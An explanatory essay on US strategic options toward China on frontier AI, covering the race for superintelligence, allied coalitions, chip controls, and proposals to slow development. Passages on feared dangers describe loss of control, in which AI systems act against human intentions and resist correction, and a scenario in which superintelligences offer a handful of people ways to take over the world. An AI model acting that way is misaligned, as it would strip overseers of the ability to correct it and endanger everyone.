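# US strategic options toward China on advanced AI, and their risks

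## The choice facing the United States

The United States and China are the two leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American policy toward China's frontier AI grew out of an older contest over trade, semiconductors and military power in Asia, but many officials and researchers now see more at stake. Some expect that within a few years companies will build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and that the first country to control it could dominate the rest. Others expect a powerful but ordinary technology, whose effects depend more on how widely factories, laboratories and armies use it than on which country first reaches a given level of capability.

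The US government can try to develop advanced AI before China does, work through allies, deny China chips, threaten or carry out sabotage, hold talks, or agree with China on limits that each side can check. It can pursue several of these at once, but some undercut others. For example, a government that is attacking Chinese data centres will have trouble negotiating inspections of them.

### Terms

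Frontier models are the most advanced AI models at a given time, so OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra counts as one in late 2026, but the best models of 2024 no longer do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. A firm that had it could assign it almost any desk job, from auditing accounts to running a research project, and expect competent work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might design a new weapon, plan a military campaign around it and find vulnerabilities in an enemy's networks, all better than the best human teams. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls superintelligence hypothetical but puts it three to five years away if model performance keeps rising predictably with model size, data and computing power.

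Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. Training one frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips (Barnett and Scher, 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*). Chips are physical objects that a government can count, destroy or refuse to sell, so much of US policy toward China targets them.

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs once AI does most AI research, because better models speed up the research that produces their successors. A modest early version may already exist. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied the developer Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities there advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with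 a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and concluded that AI doing AI research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can do little to check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A doubling of speed also falls short of an explosion, which requires each gain to produce the next.

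A country's lead is how many months or years its best AI is ahead of another country's. A decisive advantage is superiority large enough to overcome a rival's defences, including its nuclear deterrent. The United States would have one over China if, for instance, its AI could locate every Chinese missile submarine and mobile launcher and its forces could disable them all before any fired. A lead gives a country a decisive advantage only if it can turn its better software into working military capability before the rival catches up.

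### What AI can do in late 2026

Frontier models now work as agents that write and debug software, run machine-learning experiments and carry out cybersecurity tasks with little human help. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of the "time horizon" of public models, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it about half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour, and it is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. This pace made China policy urgent. If it continues, a country one year behind will have systems that can manage tasks only a tenth as long, and any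 policy that needs three years to take effect, such as a chip factory or a treaty, will apply to technology very different from what its planners had in mind.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the horizon is measured. The evaluators usually pay professionals to attempt each task and take the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks, fit a logistic curve relating its chance of success to task length, and take the length at which that chance is 50% as the agent's time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on individual tasks varies widely. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded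 on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's older set of tasks became unreliable above 16 hours, so METR built a harder one. Most of the human times for the harder set are estimates, which makes the working-week figure less certain than the one-hour figure.

AI models do less well on work that calls for judgement. Faisal describes a test in which METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research. METR's staff found none of the designs good enough to use, though Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", and every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. The gap is larger in real workplaces. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. It found that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated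 horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

Part of that gap is expected, given METR's own caveats. Its tasks are tidy and self-contained, and its human completion times come from people new to the problem, whereas an employee's work depends on context that the model lacks. The gap still matters for strategy, because choosing which research to pursue takes judgement, and an intelligence explosion would require AI to do it well.

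### The levers and who controls them

The US government does not own the leading AI companies or decide what they build, and it cannot direct investment as Beijing can. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay co-written by President Biden's former national security adviser Jake Sullivan, describes US government influence as mostly indirect. Even a statement by senior officials that AI leadership is a national priority attracts private investment, because investors then expect favourable rules.

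Funding and permitting are the most widely shared policy tools. Congress sets tax credits and research budgets, federal agencies buy AI systems and approve some energy projects, and state and local governments decide much of what gets built where. In an emergency, the president could use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives broad authority to regulate industry for national defence.

The Commerce Department has the main authority over chip exports, and its Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and grants licences. The Treasury administers the limits on American investment in Chinese AI firms. Congress can tighten either set of rules by statute, but an administration can change policy quickly on its own.

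The president manages alliances through the State Department and the Pentagon. The Development Finance Corporation, a federal lender, can pay for American AI systems in countries where private firms would not invest.

The intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command also answer to the president. A covert operation by the CIA requires a written presidential finding and notice to the intelligence committees of Congress, but no vote. The president can open diplomatic talks or sign an executive agreement alone, but a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement is quicker to make than a treaty, but the next president can quickly drop it.

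The president alone can order a cyberattack or a chip ban within days, but a lasting commitment to China or a large public investment at home needs Congress. AI companies also have some control, since they choose how fast to train new models and how much of any lead to use for safety.

### What people fear

Three dangers recur in the debate. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, consider this the default result of building superintelligence soon, and think human extinction would probably follow. The second is a war between great powers over AI, perhaps begun by a state that expects to fall permanently behind and attacks while it still can. The third is concentration of power, in which a small group uses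 its control of advanced AI to control a state or the world. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a handful of people, or one person, command the world's only superintelligences for some months, and the superintelligences offer them several options that amount to taking over the world. Barnett and Scher add a fourth danger, misuse, such as terrorists making biological weapons with AI. It is relevant to the rivalry mainly as a reason to guard models against theft.

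Being overtaken by China is a different kind of loss from the three dangers. Chinese firms would sell the better models, the Chinese military would field the better software, and American diplomats would bargain from a weaker position. These are serious losses, but countries have survived similar ones, as Britain's government did when the country lost its industrial primacy. All three dangers can arise while the United States is ahead. Being overtaken would lead to one of them if Beijing turned its lead into a decisive advantage, because power would then be concentrated in the Chinese leadership.

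Much of the disagreement over strategy starts with whether developers can keep superintelligence under control. People who think they can, and who fear Chinese dominance most, will accept considerable risk to stay ahead. Those who think control will probably fail see little difference between an American laboratory losing it and a Chinese one losing it.

### Ways of sorting the options

Barnett and Scher describe four scenarios. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development and later use them for a global moratorium. In the "US National Project", the US government races to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies in charge and little regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep progress slow by threatening to disrupt one another's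 projects. Barnett and Scher rate the danger in each scenario as follows.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" covers lasting harmful conditions such as a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are the judgement of two researchers, Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt but concede that it would be difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy. A reader more confident about controlling AI would rate the first column differently, but the war column depends much less on that belief. Export controls and alliances have no scenario of their own, presumably because they can serve a race, a standoff or a halt.

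*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, labels the main American responses by letter. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its six authors, had used the letters A to D in a 2025 essay, *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk*, where A stands for the most political will for caution and D for the least.

- Plan A is an international deal to slow development, which in the scenario delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.
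- Plan B has the US government act against China's AI programme to keep a lead, and use the time for safety.
- Plan C leaves matters to the companies, with the leading one willing to spend much of its lead on safety work.
- Plan D is a race in which the leading company will not do that, and a small number of concerned employees do what they can.
- Plan S is a longer stop, lasting decades.

The paper recommends Plan A, but one of its authors, replying to readers, called Plan S a serious proposal that AI Futures Project thinks "might even be better". *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) groups the plans into two families: a global pause (A and S), and making the best of a continuing race (B, C and, more loosely, D). In the second family, safety-minded companies would stop just short of superintelligence and study how to control it for as long as their lead allowed, perhaps two months or perhaps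 six. Chinese policy matters in both because it determines whether a pause is possible and, if not, how long the lead is.

Sullivan and Feldman start from three uncertainties rather than a list of plans. They ask whether AI progress will accelerate toward superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier or preparing to imitate and spread what others invent. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds, which call for different policies. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, the United States might need a government mobilisation on the scale of the Manhattan Project and the tightest export controls it can enforce. If copying is easy and the other two answers stay the same, a single national project is much less valuable because rivals would soon have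 whatever it built, and money would do more good in cyber and biological defences. If copying is hard and China is not racing, the United States can slow down for safety.

That last world may not last long. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. They also note that American export controls affect how hard it is to catch up, so the answers depend partly on the policy the United States chooses. METR's trend suggests that progress will accelerate on work with checkable answers, while the weak results on judgement are the best current reason to expect more uneven progress.

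The levers combine into seven main options.

| Option | Aim | Main lever |
|---|---|---|
| Reach superintelligence first | Gain a lead large enough to shape what follows | Money, permits and government purchasing |
| Build a coalition of allies | Pool strength and spread American systems abroad | Alliances |
| Slow China | Lengthen the American lead | Export and investment controls |
| Threaten sabotage | Deter either side from a bid for dominance | Intelligence and cyber forces, as a threat |
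| Attack China's AI programme | Keep a lead by force | Cyber and physical sabotage |
| Talk and work on safety in parallel | Prevent accidents and misreadings | Diplomacy |
| Agree on verified limits | Slow or halt development on both sides | Diplomacy, with monitoring of compute |

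## Reaching superintelligence before China

The case for racing has four premises: superintelligence is near, the first country to have it will gain a decisive advantage, China will get it first if the United States does not, and an American win would be better for both freedom and safety. If all four are true, the United States must be first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher recently fired by OpenAI, made this argument in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, which gave him a financial interest in the first premise.

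### Aschenbrenner's argument

In *IV. The Project*, one chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner expected an intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030. METR's measurements of late 2026 are broadly consistent with that schedule for tasks with checkable answers, but less so for work that needs judgement. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of his forecasts, rates them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

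His main example of a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War, which he discusses in another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to prepare its defenses, yet it lost the ground war in 100 hours. The American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive.

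How much military advantage a lead in AI provides depends on how much AI speeds up weapons development. Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, or more than ten times the usual pace. At ten times the pace, a country with a two-year lead makes 20 years of progress while its rival makes two. If the pace only doubles, it makes four years of progress to its rival's two, and armies have often coped with gaps of that size. He also argues that the leader could probably disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines with better sensors, sabotaging its forces with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for each missile. If Chinese leaders believed this, they would have a reason to attack first.

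Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that China's best models only matched those of second-tier American developers, but he thought China could still compete by outbuilding the United States and stealing its technology. He considered Huawei's chips good enough, though they offered perhaps a third to a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's. In ten years, China had also added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. American companies had better algorithms, but he judged their security so weak that Chinese spies could steal the algorithms or the finished models.

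Chinese models have since improved. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that they perform near the frontier and that American businesses already use them widely. It also found that much of the apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. The models' performance supports the premise that China can compete, but the extraction weakens the case for speed alone, because an American company that moves faster also gives its Chinese imitators better models to copy.

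On freedom, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could keep the Chinese Communist Party in power indefinitely. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a revolt. A ruler with obedient robots and near-perfect surveillance would not need their cooperation. Aschenbrenner says he does not know which values are right, and that he prefers democracies because they can correct their errors. On safety, he argues that only a country well ahead can afford to slow down when its AI starts behaving in worrying ways.

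His argument also depends on the premise that no agreement with China would hold. If a few months' lead is decisive, each side has an overwhelming incentive to break a treaty in secret, and he calls the hope for a treaty "fanciful". A reader who thinks inspectors could catch a secret project in time can accept his other premises and still reject the race.

### From the essay to federal policy

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, adopted the idea as the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The trade publication MeriTalk quotes the commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the work a DX rating, which obliges suppliers to fill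 its orders before others. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Helberg's claim is much weaker than Aschenbrenner's, and it would justify a large research budget as easily as a crash programme.

The Trump administration took office two months later and left development to private companies. On 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, with 103 recommendations on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The plan declared that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", but this was a different race from Aschenbrenner's. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the plan's premise is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the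 economic and security benefits for decades. The plan also favoured open models, which anyone can download, whereas Aschenbrenner warned that open release would give Beijing superintelligence.

The plan covers safety under other names. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* points to provisions on "interpretability, control, and robustness" and to government testing for biological, nuclear and cyber dangers. It concludes that the US and China both expect to manage the risks after gaining a competitive advantage.

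The Wilson Center found that by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54 and begun work on another nine. The auditors could not verify the other 33 from public records. Agencies did best on tasks they could finish by publishing something. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre evaluated several Chinese models, and the Energy Department chose four federal sites for data centres. The auditors found no finished data centres, new power supply or measurably shorter permitting times that they could credit to the plan. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its programme for exporting American AI systems, but had not publicly named a priority package. GovCIO Media & Research's *One Year Later* likewise describes agencies that have launched programmes and may only now turn to measuring results. This is modest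 progress for a policy meant to win a race, because the largest training runs need power and data centres.

The administration has departed from its light-touch approach when a security problem seemed urgent. In June 2026 it used export-control law to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for about two weeks because it feared that users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Whitford and Dress (2026) judged in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had deviated from the AI Action Plan and unsettled markets.

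In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. President Trump refused. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters the next day, and he later called the companies' concerns "a hoax". He accepted that there could be guardrails but named none, and said that winning would itself help with the risks (ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). His former AI adviser David Sacks replied that any company frightened by its own models could slow down without asking permission.

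Other Republican leaders cited China too. Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable but thought it important to stay ahead. Qi (2026) relayed both remarks in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. According to Chinese experts cited in the article, the Americans who want to slow down and those who oppose a moratorium both want to contain China. If the Chinese government shares that view, it may see even a sincere American offer to slow down as an attempt to contain China.

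### Private companies or a national project

The current approach gets its speed from competition. Several companies raise their own money and hire whom they like, without waiting for Congress to appropriate funds. The government helps by approving permits and offering land. But the country's chips and best researchers are spread across rival companies that keep secrets from one another and duplicate each other's work.

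Security is the weak point of this strategy. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agrees with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence is near but thinks unbridled competition to build it invites disaster. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he, like Aschenbrenner, writes that the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers. A company that spends heavily on security, or restricts whom it hires, also risks falling behind a competitor that does neither.

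A national project would put the leading researchers and most of the chips under one authority, which could delay a training run without worrying that an American competitor would overtake it. Aschenbrenner expects a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, with strict vetting and constant monitoring, while the government guards the data centres. He does not insist on nationalising the companies, which might instead form a joint venture with the government or work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

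The project might start slowly. Aschenbrenner himself expects the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb. Einstein's letter reached President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort didn't begin until December 1941. On METR's current trend, the length of task that AI can complete would grow more than a hundredfold over a delay that long. The project would also cost far more than earlier ones. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 0.4% of GDP in their peak years, or about $100 billion today according to The New Atlantis, while Aschenbrenner expects Congress to spend trillions on chips and power.

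A project this large would be hard to hide from Beijing, which might start its own in response. The US project would also give whoever commands it a lot of power within the United States, and Aschenbrenner suggests having the Senate confirm its leaders as one check. He thinks private control would be worse, because a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government.

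Security is the best argument for a national project, but the government could provide much of it without merging the companies. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, already directs agencies to form security partnerships with private firms. The case for a full merger is stronger if superintelligence is five or more years away, because there would be time to recover from the disruption. If it is two years away, reorganisation could use up much of the American lead.

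### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner argues that racing can serve safety because a country can "cash in" part of its lead by spending that time on safety work. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead when its AI becomes able to do most AI research. It then stops training stronger models for four months and uses its researchers and chips to work on controlling the ones it has. If China keeps a steady pace, the timeline is as follows.

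| Month | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches the threshold and pauses | 12 months from the threshold |
| 4 | Finishes the safety work and resumes | 8 months from the threshold |
| 12 | Has had 8 months of further progress | Reaches the threshold |

The pause shortens the lead by four months, to eight. Aschenbrenner mentions that a six-month delay might be necessary. A country with a 24-month lead could delay that long and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. This is why he thinks the size of the lead matters so much for safety and regards a close race as the most dangerous outcome.

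The table assumes that China cannot steal the American model. If it could, it would reach the threshold at once and could use the American pause to catch up or pull ahead. The table also treats the United States as one developer. A company that is 12 months ahead of China may be only two months ahead of its nearest American competitor, so it can safely pause for four months only if that competitor pauses too. Under the private approach, the lead available for safety may therefore be much shorter than the national lead, unless the government or the companies arrange a joint slowdown. A leader might also choose not to use its lead for safety.

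The United States could also use a lead to bargain. Once it is clear that the United States will win, Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal. China would give up its own superintelligence project and accept safety rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. He wants an alliance of democracies to make the offer, similar to the coalition Amodei proposes. Aschenbrenner models the deal on the nuclear order, in which states that gave up the bomb received help with civilian nuclear power.

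The nuclear record gives this plan limited support. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and in 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. American strength helped persuade weaker states to forgo nuclear weapons, but not the Soviet Union. China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that could break it at will.

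### Speed as a way to reduce uncertainty

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, gives a reason for moving fast that does not depend on an American victory. In her chapter of the volume that includes Brundage's, she argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe because they cannot tell defence from preparation for attack. AI makes this worse because code and data are much harder to count than missiles. The longer the uncertainty lasts, the more chances there are for a fatal misjudgement, so faster and more visible progress could be safer.

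She adds that AGI could help prevent wars. Governments could use it to forecast the effects of a blockade or sanctions, and if rivals ran similar simulations, they would be less likely to misread one another.

Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and computing use. If AGI is only a few years away, as recent trends suggest, rushing can do little to shorten the period of uncertainty, and it may deprive governments of the time they need to set up inspections and crisis channels. Her argument also depends on transparency, which conflicts with the secrecy of a national project. She admits that a country that discloses its progress may lose out to one that does not, and hopes that rivals will gradually disclose more.

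Her historical example creates a further difficulty because it supports transparency more strongly than speed. The crises she cites, over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, came after the atomic bomb had arrived, so its arrival did not end the uncertainty. Reconnaissance satellites did more to reduce it by letting each side count the other's missiles.

### What the winner would do next

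People who favour racing seldom explain what the United States would do after it won. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* describes a scenario in which the United States gets AGI a year before China. Beijing then knows that AGI is possible, learns a good deal about how to build it, and declares a national emergency to catch up. The United States could spend its year hacking Chinese AI projects, bombing them, sharing the technology, or enjoying rapid growth until China draws level. The essay argues that a government is unlikely to carry out the drastic options, that the mild ones would leave the country facing an equally armed rival a year later, and that asking the AI for a better idea is not a plan.

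President Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" is open to this criticism. The Action Plan mostly avoids it, because it treats winning as holding a large share of the world market, which a country can do without a final victory. But a race for market share gives no reason to reach superintelligence first, or to accept serious danger to do so.

Aschenbrenner answers that the winner would use its AI to strengthen its cyber and biological defences, devote part of its lead to safety, and then offer China the deal while still ahead. China might also never catch up, because an intelligence explosion could make a 12-month lead widen every month. A more modest reply is that even a temporary lead has value, since the leader could develop methods for controlling AI and give them to everyone, including China.

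The modest reply holds even if China later catches up, but it justifies only a race in which the United States stays somewhat ahead and does not gamble on control. Under Aschenbrenner's full answer, the United States would have to stop China's project by force if China refused the deal. It could do that safely only if superintelligence had already made Chinese nuclear weapons useless.

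## Building a coalition of allies

Aschenbrenner wants a group of democracies to offer China a deal once the race is won. Other writers would form the group at the start, so that all its members share the lead. One argument for this is that other countries will accept AI rules more readily from a group they can join than from Washington alone. Another is that the United States needs companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan to make advanced chips, and needs those countries' help to keep chips from China.

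### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei proposed the best-known version in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it the "entente" strategy, a term that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, also uses. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on the essay, describes these steps:

1. Democracies secure the supply chain for AI and expand their own AI quickly.
2. They block rivals' access to chips and the machines that make them.
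3. They use their lead in AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick.
4. They offer the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in return for support for the coalition's efforts to promote democracy.

Amodei expected the coalition's growth to isolate the remaining rivals until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same benefits.

Amodei's 2026 essays still call for a coalition but limit how its members may use AI. In January, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he called for democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* made this a condition of membership, requiring members to reject AI-powered repression at home. Members would share chips and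 chipmaking equipment freely, deny them to adversaries and defend one another with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could join later if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would.

Members would also coordinate their safety rules. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), Amodei wants outside assessors to test powerful models, and governments to be able to block or reverse a release if the assessors find an unacceptable risk involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research.

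The biggest change came in September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, whereas the 2024 plan had democracies scale up quickly. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei thinks companies could slow down this way without giving up the American lead. Denying China chips would therefore also buy time for safety. Anthropic estimates that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in export controls and stopping Chinese firms from extracting capabilities from American models. Anthropic competes with those firms, so it would also gain commercially from these measures. Some of the coordination between companies would need government support, which President Trump has refused.

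### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, asks members for safety rules and does not insist on democracy. O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI and a former OpenAI employee, takes his model from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which helped lead to international rules for civilian nuclear power. Members would make three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent global catastrophes, and monitor large computing providers to enforce the rules.
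- The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members.
- All members would work to keep high-risk AI from non-members, through export controls on chips and cloud computing and better security for models.

Each commitment supports the others. Regulation slows a country's growth somewhat, and shared benefits compensate for that. Export controls stop a non-member from using looser rules to attract AI companies. The coalition could expel a member that broke the rules, and that country would then lose access to frontier chips and models.

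O'Keefe acknowledges the plan's weaknesses. AI chips have many more harmless uses than uranium, so controls on them would restrict more legitimate activity. Nobody yet knows how well inspectors could check what a data centre is being used for. The plan also works best when private companies build frontier AI, because governments will be reluctant to restrict their own projects. An American national project of the kind Aschenbrenner wants would therefore undermine it.

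### What the allies supply

According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. The Gulf monarchies are not democracies, but they have energy and money to invest.

| Supplier | What it provides | Effect of withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which no other company makes | Chipmakers cannot equip new factories for the most advanced chips |
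| Taiwan | TSMC's factories, which make about 90% of advanced AI chips | Nvidia and other designers lose their main manufacturer |
| South Korea | Most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Samsung's factories | Nvidia cannot complete its AI chips |
| Japan | Wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and chipmaking equipment | Chip factories run short of materials |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar | Energy, building sites and state investment funds | American companies must find power and capital elsewhere |

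These countries are unlikely to cut off the United States. Taiwan depends on it for defence, and ASML needs American parts. They could more plausibly refuse to cut off China, which would make American export controls much weaker.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, covers more than chips. It divides the technology behind AI into eight layers and converts market shares into scores from 0 to 4. The partners in the study are the other G7 countries, the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

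| Layer | United States | Partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Network equipment | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On its own, the United States is well ahead of China only in cloud infrastructure and applications. With its partners, it also has a large lead in semiconductors and a smaller one in network equipment. China's score for models reflects the wide use of its cheap open models, but American companies still lead at the frontier.

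The chip lead matters because China's main constraint is making enough good chips. Rhodium estimates that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres running American hardware, more than double the projected US capacity. Huawei's systems use about 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing, so running them on that electricity would be equivalent to running about 110 gigawatts of American hardware, still enough to match total American computing capacity. But TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation is more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC.

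Goujon and colleagues conclude that the West can match China's scale only by pooling demand as well as production. Large sales lower the cost of each unit, pay for research and justify new factories. China has a protected home market, and Rhodium projects that Chinese consumption will grow by about twice as much as America's between 2025 and 2035. For example, China produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which fibre-optic cables need, and the small producers in the United States, Canada and Belgium can't compete at that scale. If cloud companies committed to buying from them, and governments set a minimum price, investors would have a reason to fund more production.

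Rhodium also imagines two scenarios for 2035. If the allies cooperate, they keep their semiconductor lead at 3.2 to 0.6, but China still leads in raw materials by 2.5 to 1.3. If they split, their semiconductor lead is only 2.2 to 1.8. These are thought experiments, so the numbers illustrate the argument more than they test it.

Timing matters more, because a rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years to open, and pooled demand for minerals will do little if superintelligence arrives in three. Rhodium's plan suits a long contest over markets, whereas Amodei rejects treating AI as an instrument of trade policy because he expects AI to decide military power soon. The allies' role in making chips matters on either view.

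### What Washington has built

The State Department launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure AI supply chains, in December 2025. Jacob Helberg, who had argued for a Manhattan Project for AGI, runs it as under secretary of state. Pax Silica had 24 member countries by late June 2026, according to IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). India was left out at first and joined at the AI Impact Summit in February. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes concern in India about having missed a chance to shape chip supply chains. Taiwan, the most important chip producer, had only guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*.

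Pax Silica is much looser than Amodei's coalition or O'Keefe's. Its members include the UAE and Qatar, which are not democracies. In June nearly three dozen countries also signed a statement favouring growth over strict AI regulation, as MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports. O'Keefe, by contrast, would make safety regulation a condition of membership.

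On 15 November ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes working groups on subjects such as supply chains and technology security. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the UK. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

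Little money has visibly followed. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not determine from public records how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, but as of mid-November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm a recipient. By comparison, a single large AI data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars. In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people protested against a planned Pax Silica industrial hub the size of 3,000 football fields, according to Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026).

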